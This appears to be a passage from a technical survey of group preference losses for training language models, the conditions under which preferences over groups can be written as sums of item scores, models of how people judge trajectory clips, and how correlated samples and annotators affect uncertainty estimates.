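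In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) add the strengths of the responses in each set instead of their scores. Their method, MPO, applies the strength-sum model that Huang and colleagues proposed for teams, treating each set as a team and each response as a player. Gupta and colleagues justify it by imagining that someone draws one response from the two sets combined, with probability proportional to its strength, and checks which set it came from.

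In one experiment, a reward model scored five responses to each prompt, and the top two formed the winning set and the bottom two the losing set. A model trained on these sets with MPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 49.0% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction-following. DPO scored 40.3%, but Gupta and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper. When they ran both methods on an existing dataset with Llama 3 8B, the difference was smaller, with MPO at 18.4% and DPO at 16.9%. A version of MPO that gives more weight to responses far from the average reward reached 20.1%.

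*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) compares several group losses under the same conditions. One uses the average score, as in mDPO, and another is MPO. The all-pairs loss applies ordinary DPO to every pair of winning and losing responses and averages the results. The softmax loss compares each winning response with the summed strengths of the losing set.

The losses differ greatly in how strongly they push up each winning response's score. The table shows this for an example in which the winners score 2 and 0 and the losers score 1 and −1.

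| Loss | Winner scoring 2 | Winner scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPO | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| All pairs | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Softmax | 0.15 | 0.38 |

MPO mostly reinforces the response that is already ahead, while the all-pairs and softmax losses concentrate on the one that is behind.

These differences had little effect on benchmark results. Leng and colleagues used a reward model to select the best eight and worst eight responses to each prompt, then discarded the scores. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the four losses averaged between 50.9 and 52.0 across the benchmarks, compared with 48.5 for DPO on randomly chosen pairs. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained with groups half as large, improved from 56.5 to between 57.5 and 59.6. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did not improve, scoring 32.8 with DPO and between 31.8 and 32.8 with groups. The improvement over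 DPO was also smaller when DPO used the best and worst responses instead of a random pair.

Using more responses reduces the randomness of training. Leng and colleagues prove this for the all-pairs loss, whose gradient is the average of the gradients that DPO would get from every possible pair. The proof doesn't assume that a set of responses has any value beyond that of its individual members. Larger groups helped up to about eight responses, after which the gains levelled off.

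*TabRSI* (2026) sorts generated table data into high-reward and low-reward groups and compares them using the averaged group score. Its main experiments use the loss σ(−D) instead of −log σ(D), where D is the difference between the group scores. This loss can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of badly misordered groups.

Some methods generate sets without comparing them in this way. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) samples a pool of responses, picks one unusual good response and one common poor response, and trains on that pair with ordinary DPO. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) joins several answers into one long sequence, so the policy scores them together.

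### The methods side by side

| Method | Group score | Source of the group label | Assumption about the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO and mIPO | Average of item scores | Developers build one set to be more varied, or take it from a stronger model; GPT-4o chose the winner in one test | Items contribute separately and equally |
| PopAlign | Sum of item scores, which a separate loss for each image then replaces | Developers add identities to the winning set's prompts | Every image in the winning set should score above a common baseline, and every image in the losing set below it |
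| DGPO | Sum of item scores, weighted by distance from the mean reward | Each image's own reward | Contributions add up, and items with more extreme rewards matter more |
| MPO | Logarithm of summed strengths | A reward model's scores for single responses | Strengths add up, so one very strong item can carry a set |
| *TabRSI* | Average of item scores | Rewards for generated table data | Items contribute separately and equally |
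| All-pairs loss | None | A reward model's scores, or whether each answer is correct | Every winning item is better than every losing item |
| Softmax loss | Logarithm of summed strengths, for the losing set only | A reward model's scores, or whether each answer is correct | Every winning item should beat the losing set's combined strength |

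## When can a preference over groups be written as a sum?

Most of these methods add or average the scores of individual responses. That works only if the responses can be given scores whose sums match the judge's preferences between groups, and for some reasonable judges no such scores exist.

### Swapping the shared part

Suppose two groups have an item C in common. If a group's score is the sum of its items' scores, C adds the same amount to both sides:

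r(A) + r(C) > r(B) + r(C) exactly when r(A) > r(B)

Swapping C for another item D in both groups therefore can't change which group is better. The same is true for averages when the groups are the same size. Theorists call this swap condition independence, quasi-additivity or de Finetti's axiom. It is unrelated to the statistical independence of errors.

A sum of individual scores can't represent a preference against near-duplicates. Suppose a user asks for two dinner ideas. Mushroom risotto and wild mushroom risotto are both excellent, and lentil soup is slightly worse. If the other idea is fish tacos, the user would rather have the wild mushroom risotto than the soup. If the other idea is mushroom risotto, the user would rather have the soup, because two risottos are hardly more useful than one. No additive scores can produce both choices, because the first requires the wild mushroom risotto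 to score higher than the soup and the second requires it to score lower.

The Bradley–Terry model is even stricter, because it requires the shared item to leave the win rate unchanged as well as the winner. With additive scores, the log-odds in both comparisons equal r(wild mushroom risotto) − r(soup). If the wild mushroom risotto beats the soup 70% of the time when both are paired with tacos and 30% of the time when both are paired with the other risotto, and the two comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores predict 50% for both and rate the wild mushroom risotto and the soup as equally good.

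The strength-sum rule, which adds strengths instead of abilities, can't reproduce the dinner example either. Under this rule, a strong item shared by both groups can shrink the preference between them but can't reverse it.

### Five items that no scores fit

Additive scores are impossible without the swap condition, and for a time the condition looked sufficient too. The statistician Bruno de Finetti was studying comparisons of likelihood, where an event is a set of outcomes and its probability is the sum of theirs. As van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set out, he required a ranking to cover every pair of sets, to be transitive, to satisfy the swap condition, to put no set below the empty one, and to put the full set above it. He conjectured that any such ranking comes from adding up numbers that belong to the individual outcomes. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved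 the conjecture in 1959 with a counterexample that has five items. Writing < for "is worse than", it contains these judgments:

{c} < {a, b}

{b, d} < {a, c}

{a, e} < {b, c}

{a, b, c} < {d, e}

Together, the groups on the left contain a, b and c twice each and d and e once each, and so do the groups on the right. If additive scores existed, adding up the four inequalities would imply that a number is smaller than itself. The swap condition doesn't detect this problem, because no item appears on both sides of any inequality, so there is nothing to swap.

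A complete, transitive ranking can include all four judgments and satisfy the swap condition, even though no item scores can reproduce it. One such ranking starts with provisional values of 5, 6, 11, 10 and 12 for a, b, c, d and e, and orders groups by their totals. Among pairs of groups with no items in common, only the four pairs above have equal totals. The ranking breaks those ties in the directions listed, and does the same when the same extra items are added to both groups.

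With fewer than five items this can't happen, according to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011). With exactly five, there is always a set of scores that never reverses the judge's preferences, though it may give a tie where the judge has a preference, as the provisional values do here. With six items, there may be no such set of scores.

Additivity can also fail when the groups being compared are the same size, as they are in most training methods. The counterexample uses groups of different sizes, but adding an empty response z, worth nothing, to {c} in the first line and to {d, e} in the last makes the groups in each comparison equal in size. The two sides still contain the same items overall.

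### The cancellation condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing requirement, which Dana Scott later restated in terms of linear algebra. It applies to any two lists of groups, X₁ to Xₘ and Y₁ to Yₘ, in which each item appears as many times in the first list as in the second. If each Xᵢ is no better than the corresponding Yᵢ, then each Xᵢ must be exactly as good as Yᵢ. This is because the two lists have the same total score, so if Xᵢ scored lower than Yᵢ in one pair, it would have to score higher in another.

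The swap condition covers only certain lists of two comparisons. In the dinner example, {wild mushroom risotto, tacos} beats {soup, tacos}, and {soup, mushroom risotto} beats {wild mushroom risotto, mushroom risotto}. Each dish appears once in the winning pairs and once in the losing pairs, so the preferences break the cancellation condition. If a ranking has no ties and satisfies the swap condition, lists of two or three comparisons never break the cancellation condition, so the four in the counterexample are the fewest possible.

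Lists can be of any length, so the full requirement is an infinite series of conditions, which *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) calls the finite cancellation axioms. Together with de Finetti's other requirements, they hold exactly when additive scores exist. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) restates the requirement as a search for cycles. In the counterexample, we can start with the eight items on the left, counting repeats, and replace {c} with {a, b}, then {b, d} with {a, c}, and so on down the list. Every replacement is an improvement, but after four of them we have the original collection again.

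An analyst can do this check in practice with the comparison matrix, arranging each row so that the winning group has the 1s. If some of the rows, counted more than once if necessary, add up to zero in every column, no additive scores agree with all of the judgments. Otherwise, such scores exist, by a standard result on linear inequalities.

Real judges don't always give the same answer when they see the same pair twice, so on real data the check has to use win rates. Under an additive Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds over a cancelling list must add up to zero. If the group on the right wins 60% of the time in all four comparisons of the counterexample, the log-odds add up to about 1.6. If each comparison has the same number of judgments, the best additive fit predicts 50% for all four, so it captures none of the preferences.

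Reward-modelling data can rarely show whether judges' preferences over groups can be written as a sum. When each response appears in only one comparison, the comparisons have no terms in common that could cancel and produce a contradiction. Some additive scores will then fit every judgment perfectly, even if the judges considered only variety, so a good fit is no evidence that they add up the values of individual responses.

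### Additivity for trajectories

Each step of a trajectory has to start where the previous one ended, so many combinations of steps are impossible and the results for sets don't carry over directly. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) start instead from preferences between lotteries, which are gambles that lead to different trajectories with known probabilities. They assume the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under these axioms, a person can compare any two lotteries, has transitive preferences, values lotteries in a way that varies smoothly with the probabilities, and keeps the same preference between two lotteries when each is mixed with the same third one. Such a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, with one number for each complete trajectory, but the axioms don't relate that number to the individual steps.

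Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh first add an axiom of memorylessness, which means that the past doesn't affect the ranking of possible futures from a given state. It leads to

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) · u(the rest)

where m is a positive multiplier. Each step contributes a reward of its own, but it can also change how much everything after it matters.

To remove the multiplier they need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two histories that end in the same state, L and M two lotteries over what happens next, and N and K any other lotteries. Writing ≽ for "is at least as good as", and τ₁L for history τ₁ followed by L, the axiom is that for every probability p

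p(τ₁L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁M) + (1 − p)K exactly when p(τ₂L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₂M) + (1 − p)K

This resembles the swap condition, with the history as the shared part. But the axiom covers how much better L is than M, not only which is better, because N and K are used to measure the difference. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy all of these axioms exactly when a trajectory's utility is the sum of rewards for its steps. Those rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor.

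Suppose a delivery robot carries a parcel that may already be damaged. Delivering it today is worth 4 if the parcel is intact and 2 if it is damaged, and failing to deliver is worth 0 either way. The owner prefers delivery in both cases, so memorylessness holds. The owner is then offered a choice between two coin flips, one between delivery and no delivery, and the other between no delivery and a prize worth 3. The first is worth 2 on average if the parcel is intact and 1 if it is damaged, while the second is worth 1.5 either way, so the owner's choice depends on the parcel's history. No reward for each step can therefore represent the owner's preferences if the state records only the robot's location. Adding the parcel's condition to the state solves the problem, because the two histories then end in different states and the axiom no longer applies to them.

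Combining two additive goals can also produce a goal that isn't additive. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 today, and its value falls by 10% with each day of delay. Adding the two totals gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing one day and then working, and 3.18 for playing two days and then working. The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it plays again and ends up playing forever.

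No fixed pair of rewards for working and playing leads to the best plan, because every day looks the same and such a reward always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice every day. Pitis proves more generally that goals with different discount rates can't always be combined into a reward that depends only on the current state and action if the combined preferences are to stay consistent over time. The solution is again to let the reward depend on history, which requires one extra parameter for each goal.

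Pitis also doubts that preferences between trajectories should satisfy the lottery axioms, because people often judge what happened partly by what could have happened. Preference datasets cannot be used to test the axioms directly, since they contain clips and not gambles over clips. Their only evidence of how much better one clip is than another is how often judges disagree.

### Why additive scores don't reward variety

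Additivity limits what training can achieve when developers want varied outputs. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to some prompt, and suppose a group of k responses has an additive score. The expected group score is

E[R(G)] = k · Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is linear in the probabilities. Moving 1% of the probability from one response to another changes the expected score by 0.01k times the difference in their scores, however common either response already is. Moving probability to a top-scoring response therefore never does any harm, and giving that response all of the probability is optimal. If several responses tie for the top score, every mixture of them is optimal, but so is producing the same one every time.

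The result holds even if the policy doesn't generate its responses independently. The expected value of a sum depends only on how often each response appears, so a policy that avoids repeating responses gets no higher expected total than one that samples independently and produces each response just as often.

Suppose a prompt asks for a random digit. If all ten digits get the same score, a model that always answers 3 earns as much as one that spreads its answers evenly. A reward for the whole group can favour the even spread. For example, if a judge gives a pair of answers one point when they differ and nothing when they match, the expected reward is 1 − Σ π(y)², where π(y) is the probability that the model answers y. This is 0 for a model that always answers 3 and 0.9 for an even spread, which is the only optimum. Because the probabilities are squared, the more common a digit already is,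 the less the model gains by producing it again.

The KL penalty changes the picture because it isn't linear. With the penalty, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

DPO relies on the fact that the best policy is π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute DPO's expression for the reward, β log[π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z, into the objective. That leaves

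J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π from π\*)

Only the KL divergence depends on the policy, and it is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*, and how varied it is depends on the scores and the reference model.

Item scores can now produce an even spread of digits, because setting r(y) = −β log π_ref(y) exactly cancels the reference model's bias toward some digits. Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model answers 7 with probability 0.4, 3 with probability 0.2, and each of the other eight digits with probability 0.05. Relative to those eight digits, 7 needs a score of −0.5 · log 8, or −1.04, and 3 needs −0.5 · log 4, or −0.69. The table shows the best policy for the same scores under other settings.

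| Setting | 7 | 3 | Each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model before training | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Same reference, β = 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Same reference, β = 1 | 22.0% | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Same reference, β = 0.25 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| Reference already even, β = 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | Any split |

The scores give an even spread for only one combination of reference model and β. They overcorrect when the penalty is weaker, and they nearly eliminate the digit 7 when applied to a model that already chooses evenly. The score for 7 is low because it offsets the reference model's tendency to choose 7 too often, not because any judge considers 7 a worse answer than 4.

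This also explains how mDPO could make a model's random numbers more uniform even though it averages item scores. Its item scores are log-ratios to the reference model, so they can include this kind of correction. A developer who extracted the scores and used them to train another model, or to pick the best of several samples, would be applying a correction for a different model's tendencies.

### Do people add up the steps?

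By adding up step rewards to score a clip, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare clips by their total reward. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the judge picks the first clip, the training loss is

loss = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

where μ is 1 if the judge picked the first clip, 0 if the judge picked the second, and ½ if the judge called them equally good. They left out pairs that the judge couldn't compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9P + 0.05, so that even an enormous gap in reward never takes it above 95%.

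The sum has no discounting, so it implies that people don't care when in the clip something happens. It also treats each step's value as unaffected by the steps around it. But Christiano and colleagues found that single Atari frames often gave people too little context, and someone who needs context to judge a frame may value the same frame differently in another clip. The Atari reward model did have a little context, since its input at each step was the last four observations.

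Their clips also usually started in different situations, and they acknowledged that this makes a human comparison harder to interpret. A person might prefer a clip because the agent did well in it, because it started in a good position, or because it ended in one.

### Regret and expectations

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the assumption on people directly. Their alternative is that people judge how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. Let V(s) be the total reward that an ideal agent would collect from state s onwards. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

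regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

and the log-odds of choosing a clip equal the other clip's regret minus its own. Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip takes the agent from five steps away to three steps away, and another takes it from five to seven. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50% split. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the clip that approaches the goal.

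In the experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Ordinary squares cost 1 or 2 to cross, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Knox and colleagues taught participants these values as amounts of money, let them drive the van, and then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

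Both models used the true rewards, with only the overall scale fitted to the data. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was therefore 54% for summed reward and 57% for regret. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

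The reason is that people also responded to how much the van's position improved. In a second analysis, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, they still tended to choose the clip in which it had improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

With about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned under the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clip pairs only to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs its rewards led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

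People may still be adding, because the regret of a clip is also a sum. For each step, it adds the gap between the value of the best available action and the value of the action taken. If the regret model is right, the group score is additive, but it adds shortfalls rather than rewards, and a developer who treats them as rewards has misread them. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people's own values are additive, since participants had learned a reward that was additive by construction.

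Regret depends on what the judge knows. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge, expecting it to reappear next to the treasure on the right. An algorithm that knows the real layout, and assumes that the judge does too, would conclude that the judge values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return:

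sum of rewards + V(end)

where V is now the judge's own expectation of what will follow, correct or not. Learning the reward and V separately keeps the mistaken belief out of the reward. They prove that the reward learned this way matches the judge's long-run preferences, provided that those preferences have a reward representation and that the judge compares clips by imagining how each would continue. Their computational tests recovered the reward even from choices based on false beliefs.

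Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on a learned reward sometimes did slightly better than agents given the true one, perhaps because the learned reward credited behaviour that usually comes before success. This finding has been cited as evidence that real choices reflect expectations, but the evidence is weak because the labels in that comparison came from a program that added up the true rewards. The racing game Enduro is a better example because its labels came from people. They tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the game's own score.

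When two clips start in the same state and the judge's expectations are correct, regret and bootstrapped return lead to the same predictions, because V(start) cancels. Matching the starts doesn't remove the effect of where each clip ends. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares clips that have the same start, goal and obstacles. Its model still combines step rewards into a clip score, and it also predicts the reasons people give for their choices, as extra information about what they value.

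Regret and summed reward make identical predictions for complete trajectories that have the same start and predictable results, since nothing follows the end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates feedback on complete trajectories, citing Knox and colleagues' results as a reason not to label short clips by their summed reward. However, complete trajectories make it harder to tell which steps deserve the credit. Short clips remain the usual choice, although *SP3O* (2026) points out that researchers have not justified the advantage of short clips over complete trajectories in theory.

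### When earlier steps change the value of later ones

Regret and bootstrapped return change what the judge adds up. Other models allow the value of a step to depend on what came before it. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, give the judge a hidden state h, which each step updates:

group score = Σ r(state, action, h)

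The hidden state could represent a fact missing from the agent's observations, or the judge's mood or memory. Early and colleagues mention the peak–end rule from psychology, under which people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end.

They tested the idea on five simulated tasks, using a program instead of human judges to label each trajectory with its exact total reward. Such a label is much more informative than a comparison. In one task, the agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but it observes only its position. A model that added up separate step scores predicted the total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for their best overall model, which tracks a hidden state. The task was designed to require memory, so the result shows how badly a plain sum can fail, but it doesn't measure how often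 one would fail on people's judgments.

Scoring a group as a whole can make the rewards of individual steps harder to recover. On the same task, a network that read the entire trajectory and predicted only the total did slightly better still, with an error of 0.36. But when Early and colleagues derived step rewards from changes in the network's running prediction, the average error of those rewards was 0.010, about the same as the plain sum's 0.011 and ten times that of the best hidden-state model.

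Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human preferences and also let some moments count for more than others. Their group score is a weighted sum:

group score = Σ w(t) · r(t)

The reward r(t) depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w(t) depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. A fall can therefore dominate a clip's score while uneventful steps hardly count. The same step can have a different weight in another clip, so the score is no longer additive in the sense of the swap condition.

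The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips for each task themselves, then trained agents on the learned rewards. The table shows average scores, with success rates for the robot arm.

| Reward used for training | Maze | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of step rewards | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Plain sum, each reward depending on history | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
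| Weighted sum, each reward depending on history | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

On average, the weighted sum did best among the learned rewards in all three groups of tasks, and by a wide margin in the maze. This is only indirect evidence about how people judge. The three reward models use different kinds of neural network, so part of the gap may come from the architecture. Kim and colleagues also replaced the human labels with labels from a program that added up the benchmark's rewards. The weighted model still performed strongly, even though an unweighted sum matched those labels exactly.

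The program's choices also often differed from people's. In the maze, for example, people considered which way the robot was facing, but the program did not. This shows that people weren't adding up the benchmark's rewards, but they could have been adding up something else.

Kim and colleagues drop the weights when they train the agent. At each step the agent receives only r(t), partly because w(t) depends on steps that haven't happened yet. The agent therefore maximises an unweighted sum of rewards, although the model learned those rewards as parts of a weighted sum.

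## Which independence assumptions are made, and what breaks them?

Even if a group's value really is the sum of its items' scores, estimating those scores takes assumptions about chance. A general version of the training loss is

loss = −Σ log F([R(winner) − R(loser)] / s)

where the sum runs over the comparisons, F is a logistic or Gaussian curve, and s is the size of the noise. An analyst who minimises this loss has assumed how s depends on the number of items. If R is an average over samples from a model, the analyst has usually assumed that the samples are independent draws. Adding up the terms treats each comparison as separate evidence. Taking the groups as given assumes that whatever put an item in its group had no other effect on the result. Any of these can fail while the others hold.

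### Noise that grows with the group

In TrueSkill, Herbrich and colleagues add independent noise to each player's performance, so the noise in a match between two teams of n players has a standard deviation of β√(2n). Huang and colleagues add noise once per team, drawn from the same distribution regardless of team size. The table shows the stronger team's chance of winning when its total skill is 2 points higher and β is 1.

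| Players per team | TrueSkill | Logistic team model | Gap a logistic fit would infer from TrueSkill's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 88% | 2.46 |
| 2 | 84% | 88% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 76% | 88% | 1.15 |
| 8 | 69% | 88% | 0.81 |

The last column shows the error from fitting the logistic model when the random variation comes from individual players. The same 2-point advantage looks three times as large in one-on-one matches as in teams of eight. If all groups are the same size, the scores shrink by roughly the same factor and their order doesn't change. If group sizes vary, no single set of scores fits, and items that appear mostly in large groups get scores that are too close together.

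Even scaling every reward by the same factor affects a policy trained on the scores. Dividing the rewards by three has the same effect as tripling the weight of the KL penalty, so the policy moves less than the judges' preferences would justify.

Averaging has the opposite problem. Suppose a larger and a smaller model's answers are compared, and the noise in each response has a standard deviation of 1. A model with an average lead of 0.5 then wins 64% of the time with one response per group and 79% with five. A method such as mDPO, which puts the average into a fixed logistic curve, would infer a gap of 0.57 from the single responses and 1.30 from the groups of five.

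Game results give some evidence about which noise model is more accurate. If players join teams at random, the typical gap in total skill also grows with √n, so fixed noise would make matches between larger teams easier to predict. They were harder to predict in the Halo 2 tests, where TrueSkill got the order wrong in 32.4% of one-on-one matches, 35.2% of four-a-side matches and 38.2% of eight-a-side matches. These results count against fixed noise, but not decisively, because matchmaking affects the figures and the game modes differ.

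The win-probability formula in the TrueSkill documentation adds the square of the uncertainty about each player's skill to the variance from luck. For newcomers on Xbox Live, this uncertainty adds four times as much variance as luck does.

The errors within a group may also be related. A judge who dislikes a chatty tone will mark down every chatty response in a set. If the errors in a group of n have correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

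nβ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3 in each team, the eight-player favourite in the table wins 61% of the time instead of 69%.

Ordinary pairwise data can't reveal how strongly the errors are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for Gaussian scores. If three responses are equally good on average, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. Asking judges to pick the best of three does reveal the correlations. If two of the responses are near-duplicates that appeal to the same people, the other response wins about half the time, but if tastes for all three are unrelated, it wins only one time in three. The paper's method needs data on roughly n² triples to recover the correlations among n responses, while most responses in a reward-modelling dataset appear in only one comparison.

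Keeping every group the same size is much easier, and it leaves only the overall scale unknown. With groups of different sizes, an analyst can estimate a separate scale for each size, as *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) does when measuring individual contributions to joint research, but this requires more overlap between teams. In the paper's example of five workers and five teams, the results determine every worker's contribution if the scales are known, but they can't determine the scales as well.

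### Samples that resemble one another

mDPO multiplies the probabilities of the responses in a group because it treats them as independent draws from one model. When a model answers the same prompt k separate times, that is true by construction, and Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of their loss estimate then falls roughly as 1/k.

Some of their own training sets break the independence assumption. Prescribing one story per genre, or one image per combination of gender and race, makes the responses in a set less alike than independent draws would be. If a model writes five answers in a single reply and keeps returning to its first idea, the answers might be more alike than independent draws. mIPO's correction for noise in the group averages is right only for independent draws. If the responses have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the correction is too small by ρσ² per group, or too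 large if ρ is negative. Adding responses doesn't reduce this error.

Independent draws can still overlap in what they tell a reward model. Two answers to an easy prompt will probably both be good, so the second adds little information about how the model does on prompts in general. Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. The variance of an average of n scores is (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which equals the variance for a smaller number of independent scores:

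effective n = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0.3, eight samples carry about as much information as 2.6 independent ones (8/3.1). Sixteen carry about as much as 2.9, and the effective n cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3, however many samples are drawn. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that the formula approximates a variance, so using the effective n in an exact binomial calculation gives only a rough answer.

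A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some outcomes. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones.

Leng and colleagues saw little benefit from groups of more than eight responses, and they suggest diminishing returns and added noise as the likely reasons. Correlation would produce the same pattern and could be part of the explanation, but they did not report measuring it.

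Researchers have measured the similarity of texts more often than the correlation of their scores. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated prompts had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

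Using 0.8 as ρ would be a mistake because much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same prompt have a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Some repetition remains, since the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

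The usual remedy is to use more prompts and collect fewer samples from each, which gives the judges more to read. Developers can also use the prompt to ask for varied responses, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reliably increases measured diversity. But the responses then come from a different prompt, so they are no longer drawn from the distribution whose probabilities appear in the mDPO loss.

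### Comparisons that share an annotator, a prompt or an item

Summing the loss over comparisons assumes that their results are independent, given the scores and the groups. Fang and colleagues list this among the standard assumptions of Bradley–Terry theory. Repeated judgments by the same annotator easily break it. Someone who favours long answers does so in every comparison, so twenty verdicts from that person share much of the same error. With many annotators, the estimated scores can still be about right, but the usual confidence intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if every verdict were independent.

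*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how large the effect can be in tests of language models. The reading test DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's average score was 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 after allowing for shared passages. For RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, about 45 questions derive from each rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Correcting for this widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and none of the differences between the closest top models remains significant.

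Cluster-robust intervals allow for this by adding up the errors within each cluster before squaring them. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, a design for an arena that compares computer-using agents, give the formula for Bradley–Terry ratings with one cluster per judge:

covariance = [G / (G − 1)] · H⁻¹ (Σ u uᵀ) H⁻¹

G is the number of judges and H is the curvature of the loss. For each judge, u is the sum, over that judge's comparisons, of (result − predicted probability) times the comparison's row in the comparison matrix. If a judge's errors tend to go in the same direction, they accumulate in u and widen the interval. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the interval is close to the ordinary one. The same formula works for ability-sum group comparisons, whose rows contain more 1s and −1s.

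This approach requires many clusters. If three judges had cast all 211 votes in Kovuru and Jannu's example, they would publish no interval for five agents, because the formula requires more judges than agent ratings. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8–12%.

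Alternatively, the analyst can repeatedly draw whole annotators at random, with replacement, and refit the scores each time. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Resampling doesn't make up for having few clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which had 20 clusters, reports a p-value of 0.062 for one effect from resampling and 0.050 from the cluster-robust formula. The formula can't be used for the weights of a neural reward model, because the model has far more weights than any dataset has annotators, and resampling means retraining the model each time.

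The analyst also has to choose what to cluster by. In an arena where each task appears once, clustering by task puts one comparison in each cluster and gives the same interval as not clustering, so Kovuru and Jannu cluster by judge. When annotators and prompts both recur, clustering by only one of them does not account for the dependence that the other creates.

Group methods can produce comparisons that are far from independent. An all-pairs loss turns eight winning and eight losing responses into 64 pairs, but those pairs contain only 16 responses. Geng and colleagues used model-level labels, which amount to a single cluster, and no formula can estimate from these labels how often they are wrong for individual answers.

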